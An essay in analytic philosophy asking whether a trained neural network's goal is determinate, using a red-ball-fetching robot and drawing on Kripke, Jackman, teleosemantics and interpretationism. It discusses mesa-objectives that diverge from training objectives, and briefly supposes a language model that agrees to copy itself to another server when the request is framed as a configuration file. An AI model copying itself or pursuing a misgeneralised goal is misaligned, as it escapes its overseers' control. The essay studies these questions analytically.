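If some of a person's dispositions are mistakes, others might still show what the person means. One proposal is to look at what they would do in ideal conditions. Someone who means addition would give the correct sum if they were rested and careful and had unlimited time and memory. Kripke replies that there are many ways to enlarge a brain, and some of them might make the person calculate strangely. If we count only the ways that leave them adding correctly, we are assuming that they meant addition.

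Improving the robot raises the same difficulty. If developers retrained it to notice corners, it might leave the cube alone. If they instead retrained it to recognise red in dim light, it might fetch the cube more reliably. Each change improves its eyesight in a way that is relevant to only one of the two goals.

A fairer test leaves the weights alone and improves only the input. The developers could turn up the lights, or let the robot see the cube from several sides. If the robot then put the cube down and looked for a ball, that would be good evidence that picking up the cube had been a mistake. But a brightly lit close-up may also be unlike anything in training, and then the robot's response could be as accidental as its response to the cube.

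Jackman also rejects the idea of a privileged set of dispositions and holds that all of a speaker's dispositions together fix meaning. Suppose a speaker is disposed to call a distant raccoon in poor light a cat. Doing so is a mistake because it conflicts with more firmly entrenched dispositions, such as calling the animal a raccoon when he gets closer and denying that cats turn into raccoons when someone shines a light on them. Each disposition is presumed correct unless it conflicts with enough of the others.

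Jackman's approach works better for a network than an appeal to ideal conditions does. If the robot fetches red cubes, red cones and red hats, leaves blue balls alone, and never does anything that conflicts with this pattern, the approach implies that its goal is to get red things. A sceptic who insists that its goal is to get balls would have to identify a disposition that conflicts with the fetching. The network that usually chose the yellow gem over the red line would probably count as having the goal of getting yellow things. So the possibility of error alone doesn't make a goal indeterminate.

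Patterns can also extend far beyond the examples that produced them. Jackman notes that he can add 1 to a number of any length ending in 7 by changing the 7 to an 8, without reading the rest. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar about functions on lists. Suppose one can delete chosen items, or replace items with others, either before or after applying a function and get the same result. Then if the function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it must reverse every list. If a network followed this pattern but garbled some lists of 20,000 items, there would be good reason to call those outputs errors. Lewis and colleagues admit that a sceptic could raise the same doubts about these symmetries.

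Jackman accepts that his account leaves some questions unanswered. For example, nothing in how people use the word "table" determines exactly how many atoms one can remove from a table before it stops being one. He compares meaning to a centre of gravity, so if past use supports plus and quus equally, dispositions can settle which one is meant. If a network's dispositions also support different goals equally, nothing of this kind remains to settle which goal it has. This may be true of a robot that fetches the cube from the left and ignores it from the right, puts it down as often as it keeps it, and treats blue balls in the same way.

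Networks may also be less disposed than people to check their work, withdraw what they said or feel foolish, and these are the dispositions that matter most here. The red-ball robot picks up an item, drops it in the bin and moves on. If nothing in its training rewarded a second look at red objects, it may have no stable response to discovering that one of them has corners. Language models have more of these dispositions, since they can answer questions about their earlier answers and often revise them.

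### Random choices and many wordings

Many networks don't have fixed outputs. Their weights determine only the probability of each action, and a random draw selects one. These probabilities are as definite as a single output would be, so randomness doesn't by itself mean that a fact about the network's goal is missing. But it does add another way to disagree about which actions are mistakes.

Suppose the robot fetches the cube with probability 0.6 and leaves it with probability 0.4. If it is optimal, fetching and leaving must be equally good by its standard, since an optimal agent never takes a worse action. But many methods assume Boltzmann rationality, where an action's probability is proportional to exp(βA). Here A is how good the action is compared with the best one, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. On this assumption, the robot prefers fetching by ln(0.6/0.4)/β, or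 about 0.41/β, and leaves the cube by mistake 40% of the time.

The people who run a language model also choose a temperature, which controls how random the draw is. If the figures of 0.6 and 0.4 came from a model choosing between two words, halving the temperature would change them to about 0.69 and 0.31. A temperature near zero would make the first word almost certain. The weights are the same throughout, so they fix what the model will do only in combination with the temperature.

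The wording of a prompt is a bigger complication. Frozen weights determine the model's response to each exact text, but people ask what a model would do in a situation, and many texts can describe the same situation. The format can change the response, as it did for Betley and colleagues' finetuned model. Suppose a model would refuse to copy itself to another server if the request were written as a sentence, but would comply if it were written as a configuration file. Both responses are fixed, but the model has no single response to being asked to copy itself.

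The result of a vote among all the wordings depends on how much weight each one gets. In training, the frequency of each kind of text provides at least one natural weighting. Outside the training distribution there is no natural weighting, and a model may refuse under most wordings with one weighting and comply under most with another.

People are inconsistent in this way too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. When someone points this out, a person can think it over and settle on one answer. A language model can do the same within a conversation, but it won't carry that answer into the next conversation if its weights stay frozen and it has no other memory.

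## Can internal mechanism, training history or simplicity settle the goal?

A complete list of the red-ball robot's outputs doesn't show whether fetching the red cube was a mistake. The robot's internal workings or training history might show this. If several goals fit both, the right one may be the most natural or sensible of them.

### An objective inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, treat having a goal as a matter of internal structure. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything, although the person who designed it was an optimizer. When training produces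 a network that is itself an optimizer, they call its objective the mesa-objective, and they call the criterion that the training algorithm used to choose between networks the base objective.

This definition could rule out some explanations that fit all the robot's outputs. A robot that hates balls but always acts against its preferences would presumably run a different algorithm from one that wants balls, and someone who understood the wiring could tell them apart.

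Networks with the same behaviour can differ inside. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave pairs of networks different early training and then the same final training. Most pairs came to behave alike but kept substantially different internal representations, and in one test the difference persisted through 50,000 updates on shared data. It is less clear that such differences matter for goals. Given plenty of data, simple classifiers that read the networks' internal activity did about equally well on both members of a pair, so roughly the same information was probably available in both.

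Suppose the robot contains a detector and a planner. The detector gives each item in view a number between 0 and 1. The planner predicts where several routes would lead and chooses the one that puts the highest-numbered item in the bin. This robot counts as an optimizer, and it pursues its goal with one part and misjudges items with another. If the number stands for how likely an item is to be a ball, the robot's goal is to put balls in the bin, and the detector makes an error when it gives the red cube a high number.

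But the detector developed in a room where every red thing was a ball, so its number might just as well represent redness, in which case the cube counts as a success. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar agent, which learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. In new mazes, they say, it might reliably go to blue doors or to red objects that aren't doors. They don't discuss an agent whose objective doesn't distinguish between the two. In a footnote, they say they assume search provides enough structure for an objective to be coherent, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

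### Varying colour and shape separately

Researchers can learn much more by intervening. First they could show the detector a red ball, a red cube, a blue ball and a blue cube, and record which internal numbers change with colour and which with shape. They might find a colour number that is high for anything red, and a shape number that is high for balls but also for a distant red cube.

Next they overwrite each number at the point where the planner reads it. If they changed the colour number earlier, the detector might use it to compute the shape number, and the change would also reach the planner through the shape number.

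| Overwriting the colour number | Overwriting the shape number | What the robot seems to be after |
|---|---|---|
| has no effect | redirects the robot | balls, with colour as a clue to shape |
| redirects the robot | has no effect | red things |
| redirects the robot | redirects the robot | both |

In the first case, there is a good argument that the cube was a mistake. Researchers could strengthen that argument by letting the robot get closer to the cube. If the shape number then falls while the colour number stays high, and the robot turns away, the robot has a standard for shape separate from colour and has used it to correct itself.

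The harder case is a robot with only one such number. Say it is 1 for a red ball, 0.8 for a red cube, 0.3 for a blue ball and 0 for a blue cube, and overwriting it redirects the robot. The researchers then know that this number drives the planner and that colour affects it more than shape does. But it could be a ball signal that relies too heavily on colour, a redness signal that round outlines disturb slightly, or a signal for whatever resembles the items in the training room. (The cheese channels in the maze network leave a similar question open.)

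A close match between an internal signal and some feature of the world doesn't settle this either. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and his team used probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, which is strong evidence that the model keeps track of the board. But in the red-ball room, a probe that learned to detect balls would be exactly as good at detecting red things, and only items like the cube could show which of the two it had found.

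According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that causes alone can't determine what a state represents. If the detector's number represented whatever raises it, it would represent "ball or red cube", so it could never be wrong about a red cube. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports that doubts about purely causal accounts are widespread, and that philosophers appeal to history partly to settle what causes leave open.

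### The frog and the fly

Teleological theories of content hold that what a representation represents depends on functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) credits this approach, known as teleosemantics, to Ruth Millikan and names David Papineau and Karen Neander among those who elaborated it. Fred Dretske developed a related account in which learning is central.

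On these views, a state's function is whatever it did in the past that explains why evolution or learning kept it. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped animals survive and the noise didn't. A function also provides a standard of error, so a heart that stops pumping has failed even though it still obeys the laws of physics.

Because training resembles natural selection, philosophers have extended to networks the idea that a trait's function depends on its selection history. The 2024 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* says that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the model's error during training. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), drawing on work by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, counts an outcome of a behaviour as a success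 if past outcomes of the same kind helped create or reinforce the system's disposition to behave that way.

The outcome that reinforced the robot's fetching was a red ball in the bin. A red cube in the bin is the same kind of outcome if the kind is "red thing in the bin", but not if it is "ball in the bin", and in training the two always happened together.

This is a version of the best-known problem for teleosemantics. A frog snaps at small dark things moving across its field of view, and in a pond most of these are flies. Fodor pointed out that a frog aiming at flies and a frog aiming at black dots would catch the same number of flies there, so natural selection couldn't favour one over the other. He called this the disjunction problem, because contents such as "fly or pellet" fit the frog's history as well as "fly" does, provided no pellets ever came past.

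According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a theory suffers from indeterminacy if it allows several contents where science and common sense expect only one. The paper's example is a type of neuron called TSDN, whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

Different versions of teleosemantics choose between such candidates. Neander holds that a perceptual state has the function of responding to certain features of the environment. The frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving, so that is what its state represents. Millikan looks at how the rest of the animal uses the state. Snapping helped only when there was something to eat, so on her approach the state represents food. On Neander's approach, the robot's detector seems to represent whatever visible feature it responds to, perhaps redness. On Millikan's, it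 seems to represent whatever had to be in the gripper for the robot to earn its point. Both answers are fairly definite, but they differ for the cube.

Rosenberg replied to Fodor that the frog never had a precise content for selection to fix. This is plausible when the candidates are "fly" and "fly or pellet" and the pond has no pellets. But it doesn't follow for every pair of features that occur together, because selection may have depended on only one of them.

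### Selection of and selection for

Fodor later took his argument further, claiming that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which of them natural selection favours. Sober replied in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) with the example of a toy that sorts marbles. Some marbles are round and some are square, and all the round ones are red. Someone pours them through a filter with round holes, and only red marbles come out.

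There was selection of red marbles, since they were the ones that passed, but selection for roundness, because they passed by being round. A round green marble would also have passed. Sober defines selection for a trait as meaning that having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. This can be true of one trait and false of another that always accompanies it.

Fodor accepted this about the toy because he thought its mechanism settles the matter. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature shouldn't settle it too. I think this is a good question, because the fact that a frog gets energy from flies and none from dots is as definite as the shape of a hole. *Darwin and Disjunction* makes a related point about foraging theory, the branch of biology that explains how animals find food. A representational state looks like a solution to a problem the animal faces only under certain descriptions,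 and the theory's generalisations depend on those descriptions.

The red-ball room becomes a version of Sober's toy if the bin has a round hole in its lid and a sensor below that triggers the reward. The red balls earned reward because they were round, and painting them blue would not have affected the sensor. The robot's history therefore contains selection for fetching round things, but only selection of fetching red ones.

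The rule about reinforced outcomes settles what the developers rewarded, but not what the network learned. The robot's circuits might respond only to colour, and training would then have strengthened them because the things they picked out happened to fit through the hole. Under the rule, carrying a red cube to the bin would be a failure. But if the planner reads only a colour number, and reads it correctly, better eyesight wouldn't stop the robot from going after red cubes.

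Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it is optimized to do, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, yet someone who decides not to have children needn't have made a mistake by their own standards. Training history is good evidence of a network's purpose, but the purpose may differ from the goal.

The difficulty is worse when two robots are identical. Suppose two teams train robots from the same starting weights, using the same images in the same order and the same random draws. The first team's bin checks only for shape, and the second team's checks only for colour. Everything in the room that passes one check also passes the other, so both robots get the same rewards and the same weight updates, and they end up as exact copies. If history fixes goals, fetching the cube is a mistake for the first robot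 and a success for the second.

A committed teleosemanticist can accept this result, which is definite. But knowing which robot was which would not help someone decide whether to let either into a new room, because both would do the same things there and correct themselves in the same cases.

The opposite case is a system with the right internals and no history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses Swampman, an imaginary being physically and functionally just like an ordinary person but without that person's past. Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman would not immediately have settled representational content. By the same reasoning, if a random-number generator happened to produce the robot's weights, the resulting robot would at first have no goal, even about red balls. Novel objects are also awkward for these theories. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) observes that people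 care a great deal about iPads, which played no part in human evolution, just as the cube played no part in the robot's training.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that an AI system's function comes from what people design, deploy or use it to do, rather than from its training history. On this view, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training only taught it to predict text.

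Parts of the system then get their functions from what they contribute, whether or not anyone knows what that is. Ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form structures that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but according to the abstract those minerals still had the function of forming the structures. Similarly, if people use the robot to fetch red balls, its detector has the function of finding red balls, and it malfunctions when it gives a cube a high number.

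This standard is sensible for an engineer who wants to repair the robot, but it rules out unintended goals by definition, as does appealing to the designer's intentions in the case of Kripke's adding machine.

In an online discussion, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan comments that no existing informational or teleological account gives mental representations content as fine-grained and determinate as we assume they have. Her point applies to people as well as robots. It suggests that physical and historical facts may never determine content without a further principle for choosing between the contents that fit them.

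### The best interpretation

Interpretationism supplies such a principle. It holds that a system has the beliefs and goals that the best overall interpretation assigns to it. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate this with an imaginary interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla but starts with no information about her thoughts. They ask whether those facts, together with some general principles of interpretation, entail what Karla believes and wants.

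The philosopher David Lewis proposed several such principles. His Rationalization Principle requires the interpreter to assign Karla beliefs and desires that make sense of her choices, by showing that she does what she expects to have the best results. His Principle of Charity requires the assigned beliefs to be reasonable given her evidence.

In 1983, Lewis added that some properties are more natural than others, and that natural ones are more eligible to be what a thought is about. Electric charge is perfectly natural, and being round is less so but still fairly natural. Being either a ball in this room or a grey box in any other room is much less natural than both. On his view, if two interpretations fit Karla's behaviour equally well, the one with the more natural contents is right.

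Charity and naturalness can favour different goals. Charity towards the robot favours saying that it wants red things, because its opinion of the cube is then correct. Taken to an extreme, the same reasoning would count every apparent mistake as a success at some contrived goal. Naturalness prevents this by penalising contrived goals, but it may also favour saying that the robot wants balls rather than red things.

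J. Robert G. Williams, a recent defender of interpretationism, has pointed out that many interpretations can be consistent with an agent's behavior. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe his example of "bubble interpretations", on which an agent gives very little credence to events beyond its immediate surroundings and doesn't care about them. For example, everything a robot has done so far is consistent with it wanting red balls only in the room it is in and being indifferent to everything else.

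Williams's own defence requires more than consistency. The right interpretation must make the agent reasonable in substance, with beliefs that its evidence supports and aims that make sense for it to have. This rules out the bubble interpretation for a person, because people have excellent evidence of a world outside the room and good reasons to care about it. But it is hard to see what would make balls a more reasonable aim for the robot than red things, so Williams's standard may leave several interpretations of the robot.

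### Splitting a choice into belief and desire

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson attack interpretationism at an earlier stage. Lewis and Donald Davidson, another leading interpretationist, hoped to derive Karla's beliefs and desires from her preferences using a theorem about Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. In that theory, every proposition has a probability p and a desirability u, which measures how good it would be for the proposition to be true. A proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0. The theorem shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, at least one assignment of probabilities and desirabilities fits them.

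Unfortunately, the preferences also fit other assignments, because they fix only the product of the two numbers. For a suitable constant c, one can replace them with

p′ = p(1 + cu) and u′ = u/(1 + cu)

The product p′u′ is the same as pu for every proposition. As long as 1 + cu is always positive, the order of the desirabilities stays the same too, so the new numbers predict the same preferences. With c = 0.5, a robot with preferences about the next item it will meet might fit both of these descriptions:

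| Proposition | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next item is a ball | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| The next item is red | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

On the first description, the robot thinks a red item is more likely than a ball, and on the second it thinks the opposite. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example is a woman whose preferences are compatible both with thinking that snow is more likely in London than in Copenhagen and with not thinking so. As in the earlier problem of wanting and misjudging, a strong desire with a weak belief can produce the same preferences as a weaker desire with a stronger belief.

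The alternative numbers are unavailable if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are like that, and find it implausible that anyone would need such preferences to have beliefs. They argue that other decision theories have at least one of three problems: they leave the same choice open, set conditions that no ordinary agent meets, or need information about the agent's mind that the interpreter isn't supposed to have. A robot that fetches the cube from the left and ignores it from the right would probably fail to meet those conditions too.

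The objection is strongest against an interpreter who works from choices alone. Lewis's interpreter also knows what happens inside Karla's head. In a robot with a separate detector and planner, such an interpreter might find the probability in one place and the desirability in another. In a robot with the single number described earlier, the interpreter couldn't separate them this way, because that number could be a probability, a desirability or the product of the two.

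Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there are facts about what Karla believes, and conclude that this method of interpretation fails to find them. Lewis and Davidson would say that her mind is indeterminate exactly where the best interpretations differ. Lewis expected only a little indeterminacy, such as there might be in "the confused desires of the compulsive thief". He thought anything worse would mean that we had not yet found all the principles of interpretation.

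Davidson tolerated more indeterminacy, and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales. This comparison understates the problem in the robot's case. Which of two days was hotter is the same on either scale, but whether the robot did what it was trying to do depends on which account of it we use.

### Contents with no human name

The candidates so far have all been easy for people to describe. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that an AI's states might have contents that no human language can express. They imagine a community where lifespans are falling and nobody knows why, so researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor and gives several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system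 as examples of it. It may have found a definite pattern for which people have no word or concept.

Cappelen and Dever think that interpreting an AI system in the manner of Quine and Davidson could fail in two ways. The interpreter might recognise that the system sorts things intelligently but have no category that sorts them the same way. Or the method might not apply at all, because it needs a subject with beliefs and desires, or at least rational actions, and the system might have none of these.

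They also describe ways around this. One, which they call bridging, is to find a human concept that resembles or overlaps with the alien one. Another is to adopt the alien concept. People could introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever property the system picks out when its red light flashes.

The red-ball detector may well have a content of this kind. A number that is 1 for a red ball, 0.8 for a red cube and 0.3 for a blue ball doesn't closely match redness or roundness, but it might exactly track some third property. If so, the robot's goal is definite, and the question "balls or red things?" has no answer only because it omits the right option. An interpreter who tried only human concepts and found that two fit equally well could easily mistake an alien goal for an indeterminate one.

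Alien content doesn't remove the original difficulty, though. The word "gloobish" means whatever property the system picks out. If two properties fit the system's workings and history equally well and differ only in cases it has never encountered, the word's meaning is just as indeterminate as the system's goal.

### Whose simplicity?

Appeals to simplicity need a standard, and the available standards give different answers about the robot. Lewis's naturalness is supposed to depend on the world, not on any observer. By that standard, roundness seems more natural than redness, because all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre, whereas red surfaces have various physical properties that happen to affect human eyes in a similar way.

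The robot's camera directly records the amount of red light at each point, so one layer of the network can find red patches by comparing colours, while finding a round outline takes several steps. Redness is therefore probably simpler than roundness for the network. The network that usually chose the yellow gem over the red line behaved as one would expect if colour were also simpler than shape for it.

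Each has some merit. The goal in question is the network's, and the network's own categories shape how it generalises. But as *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out, "simplicity" is ambiguous. It can mean having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, which makes it another word for likelihood, or it can mean the actual biases of training. Both senses can help predict which detector the robot will develop, but once the detector exists and researchers have examined it, neither settles what would count as an error by the detector.

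Human standards have an advantage because "goal" is a human word, and people apply it to each other with some success. Still, they don't always agree on how it applies. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three people with different beliefs, desires and evidence would each reach a different charitable interpretation of the same person, Karla.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more radical possibility but don't pursue it. Language models may be so different from existing minds that there is no determinate fact about how our present concepts apply to them, and it might be better to ask which new concepts to design.

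### A tie on every standard

A case in which all the standards agree would be easier to assess, and we can use symmetry to construct one. A robot sorts cards into a left tray and a right tray. Each card has two arrows, one printed above the other. In training, both arrows on a card always point the same way, and the robot is rewarded for putting the card in the tray they point to. The reward program reads a barcode that identifies the card's batch, so neither arrow causes the reward. We also stipulate that the robot steers round obstacles and picks up any card it drops, to make sure that it has some goal.

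After training, the robot gets a mixed card, whose arrows point in opposite directions. There are four rules that fit the training cards and assign each mixed card to one tray:

| Rule | Upper arrow left, lower arrow right | Upper arrow right, lower arrow left |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the upper arrow | left tray | right tray |
| Follow the lower arrow | right tray | left tray |
| Left, unless both arrows point right | left tray | left tray |
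| Right, unless both arrows point left | right tray | right tray |

Swapping the two arrows turns the first rule into the second and leaves the other two unchanged. Swapping left and right for both the arrows and the trays turns the third rule into the fourth and leaves the first two unchanged. Any standard of simplicity that prefers one rule in either pair to the other must therefore favour upper over lower, or left over right, and nothing about the robot makes that standard better than one with the opposite preference.

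The robot's history is equally even-handed, and its mechanism can be too. Let its score be

score = w₁ × upper + w₂ × lower

where an arrow counts as 1 if it points left and −1 if it points right. The robot uses the left tray for positive scores and the right tray for negative ones, and chooses at random if the score is 0. If both weights start at zero and training aims for scores of 1 and −1, they end at 0.5 each, as they did for the linear red-ball robot. Every mixed card then scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Turning over either arrow changes the score by the same amount, so intervening on them separately reveals no difference.

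An objector can look for a goal that has no twin. The goal might be to put each card in a tray that at least one arrow points to, in which case either tray will do for a mixed card. Or it might require both arrows to point to the tray, in which case neither will do. The principle of charity gives some support to the first goal, since the robot would then never fail. The training history is some evidence against both, because every card in training had exactly one right tray. A score of 0 also doesn't show whether the robot is indifferent between the trays or unsure which is right. A more sophisticated robot might show doubt by turning the card over to look at the barcode, but this one looks at each card only once.

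So the twins tie exactly. Whether some even-handed goal beats them depends on how much weight charity should have relative to history. If there is no fact about the right weighting, there is no fact about which tray is right for the card.

### How much indeterminacy survives?

Real networks start from random weights, so exact ties must be very rare. If the card robot's weight on the upper arrow had started slightly higher than the other, it would have stayed higher, and the robot would have followed the upper arrow on every mixed card. "Follow the upper arrow" would then fit its outputs better than any other rule in the table, breaking the tie. One could still doubt whether such a small accident of the starting weights decides what the robot is trying to do.

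Conflicts between the standards are probably much more common. Take a red-ball robot whose bin has a round hole and whose detector produces a single number that depends mostly on colour. Its training history and Lewis's naturalness both favour balls, while charity and the network's own simplicity favour red things. Examining its internal mechanism can show what drives the detector, but not how to weigh these considerations. If there is a correct way to weigh them, the robot has a definite goal that nobody yet knows how to work out. If there isn't, it may have no definite goal when it meets the cube.

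Mechanism, training history and simplicity together rule out many candidate goals. If a robot has distinct signals for colour and shape, interventions on them can show whether it wants an object or has mistaken it for something else. Training history can show which of two features earned the reward, and a preference for natural goals can rule out those that change for no reason when the robot leaves the training room. A few sensible candidates can still remain if training never separated them and the network has no internal distinction corresponding to the difference. Lewis might answer that any serious tie only shows that we are missing a principle. He may be right, but a further principle would reveal a fact about the robot only if it were more than a convention for breaking ties.

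## Can a goal become settled only when a new case arises?

People run into similar ties when they apply a familiar word to something nobody had in mind when they learned the word. In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined finding what looks like a cat in the next room. It purrs when he pats it, but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. He asked whether we should call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Our past use of the word "cat" doesn't seem to settle this.

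Waismann called this feature of words open texture. As Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the other facts determine whether the word applies. The indeterminacy claim is the corresponding claim about goals.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. We can reduce vagueness by making a rule, such as calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. But no rule for "cat" would cover every creature that might turn up, because we can't foresee which of a cat's usual features a creature might have while lacking the others.

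Proxies that have always occurred together sometimes do occur separately in real life. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of the word "mother". People used to take it for granted that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Producing the egg and carrying the child were entangled proxies, like redness and roundness in the training room. Now one woman can produce the egg, another can carry the child and a third can bring it up. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts note that speakers can deal with such a case by making a decision, by letting the word have several senses, or by coining new terms such as "gestational mother".

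Waismann thought that even "gold" has open texture, since we might find a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would reply that "gold" already refers to whatever real kind our samples belong to, so scientists could discover whether the new substance is gold. This reply resembles Lewis's appeal to eligibility. It is less convincing for "mother", because we may know everything about who did what and still not know whom to call the mother. The reply also matters because Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Our hesitation about the gigantic cat could be ordinary ignorance of biology.

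### The islanders and the aeroplane

Mark Wilson's "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) has an example in which the order of events matters. Jackman retells it in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999) with an islander called Edwin, who lives on a remote island where all birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves" and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive.

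If Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the air, he calls it an ave. When it lands and he finds that it isn't alive, he concludes that some aves are not living things. If he first sees an aeroplane on the ground, he doesn't call it an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that things other than aves can fly. In both cases he gives up whichever belief conflicts with his first classification and thinks he is using the word as he always has.

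Jackman gives a similar example from the history of zoology. Around 1820, "Grant's zebra" became the name of a type of zebra from Kenya. A few years later, naturalists named a type from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra", and only afterwards found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, he suggests, "Grant's zebra" would probably have come to cover the whole species. Someone who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet would then have been wrong, because the zebras in Zimbabwe don't have them.

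Wilson suggested that, before the aeroplane came, "ave" partly referred to birds and partly to flying things. On this account, "Some aves are tasty" was true, because it is true of both. "All aves lay eggs" was neither true nor false, because it is true of birds but not of everything that flies. Seeing the aeroplane then changed the word's meaning by removing one of these two referents.

Jackman prefers temporal externalism, the view that the later use of a word helps to determine what it meant earlier. If Edwin goes on to call aeroplanes aves, then "ave" meant "flying thing" all along, although nothing had settled this before the aeroplane came. The later meaning must preserve about as much of the earlier usage as any rival meaning would. The word "girl" once applied to boys as well, and when people stopped using it that way, they changed its meaning rather than discovering that earlier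 speakers had been mistaken about boys. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman applies the view only to changes with an epistemic motive, such as getting the facts right, and not to changes made for practical reasons.

*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* criticizes this account, arguing that it requires Edwin to have had a stable belief about aves with a gap for future events to fill. A belief about water can have a harmless gap like this. Someone can believe that water is whatever substance is in the lakes, and that substance is already there, whether or not they know its chemistry. But nothing on the island yet fills the gap in Edwin's belief. Jackman's *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use* defends the account by pointing out that we credit earlier speakers with more definite meanings than their usage up to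 then could support. Jackman infers that either future use counts or meaning doesn't ultimately rest on use. But we could also stop crediting those speakers with such definite meanings, as Wilson's account allows.

Edwin's feeling that he always meant "flying thing" can't decide between these accounts, because he would have felt just as sure about "bird" if the first aeroplane he saw had been on the ground. The same applies to an AI that says, after thinking about the cube, that its goal was always red things. Even if temporal externalism were true, it wouldn't help the AI's developers much, because they have to decide whether to let the robot into a new room before they can know a fact that depends on what it does there.

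### Happiness in extreme cases

Values, like the meanings of words, can agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, notes that people with a strong grip usually have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arms. He thinks happiness works similarly, because it combines several things that tend to go together, including positive emotions and a sense of meaning. People who agree about which of their neighbours are happy may disagree completely about an extreme case, such as a universe made entirely of nervous tissue in a state of euphoria.

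A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose we score each life for pleasure and meaning, with 5 as an ordinary score for both. We could rate the life by averaging the two scores or by taking the square root of their product. A life with 6 for pleasure and 4 for meaning gets 5 by the first method and about 4.9 by the second. A life with 1,000 for pleasure and 0 for meaning gets 500 by the first method and 0 by the second. People don't judge ordinary lives precisely enough to show which formula they use, and they may have nothing in their heads beyond a rough habit of judging that fits both.

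Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many combinations of planner and reward fit one policy. Armstrong calls a related problem model splintering, which arises when an agent's picture of the world changes and the features that defined its goal no longer apply clearly. For example, the goal of a system built to help mothers would splinter when the system learned about surrogacy.

These human examples make it easier to believe that a network's goal could be indeterminate. People have goals, yet there may be no fact about whether a life of pure euphoria would satisfy someone's wish to be happy. So we can't argue that a real goal must be determinate in every situation.

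The same examples might suggest that the problem is ordinary and harmless. We get by with words like "cat" and "mother" because difficult cases rarely come up, and when one does, people can usually talk it over before they act. A gap in a robot's goal could be just as harmless if the robot stopped and asked what to do. Its developers could even choose the answer they liked best without overruling any goal it already had.

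But the red-ball robot doesn't stop to ask. It also reaches the limits of its training much sooner than we reach the limits of the word "cat", because red cubes are far more common than animals that come back from the dead. A more capable system might seek out extreme cases. If it searches for the happiest possible life by some learned standard, it will tend to find cases where different ideas of happiness conflict, which most people meet only in philosophy books.

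### How reflection might produce a goal

A system that can think about its own behaviour might fill some of these gaps itself. Thane Ruthenis describes how in the essay *Value Formation*. He imagines an agent with many heuristics, each of which recommends actions in response to some part of the agent's model of the world. Fixed heuristics aren't enough for a complex environment, so training also builds a general-purpose search into the agent, which looks for actions that would bring about a desired state of the world.

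Ruthenis doesn't expect training to point this search directly at reward. That would bypass the heuristics, which contain useful knowledge the agent has nowhere else. He expects the heuristics to determine what the search works on at first, while the search gradually builds a model of what each heuristic does. It can track when a heuristic becomes active, or simulate a situation and check how the heuristic responds. From this it infers a contextual goal, which is a feature of the world and the value the heuristic tends to keep it near.

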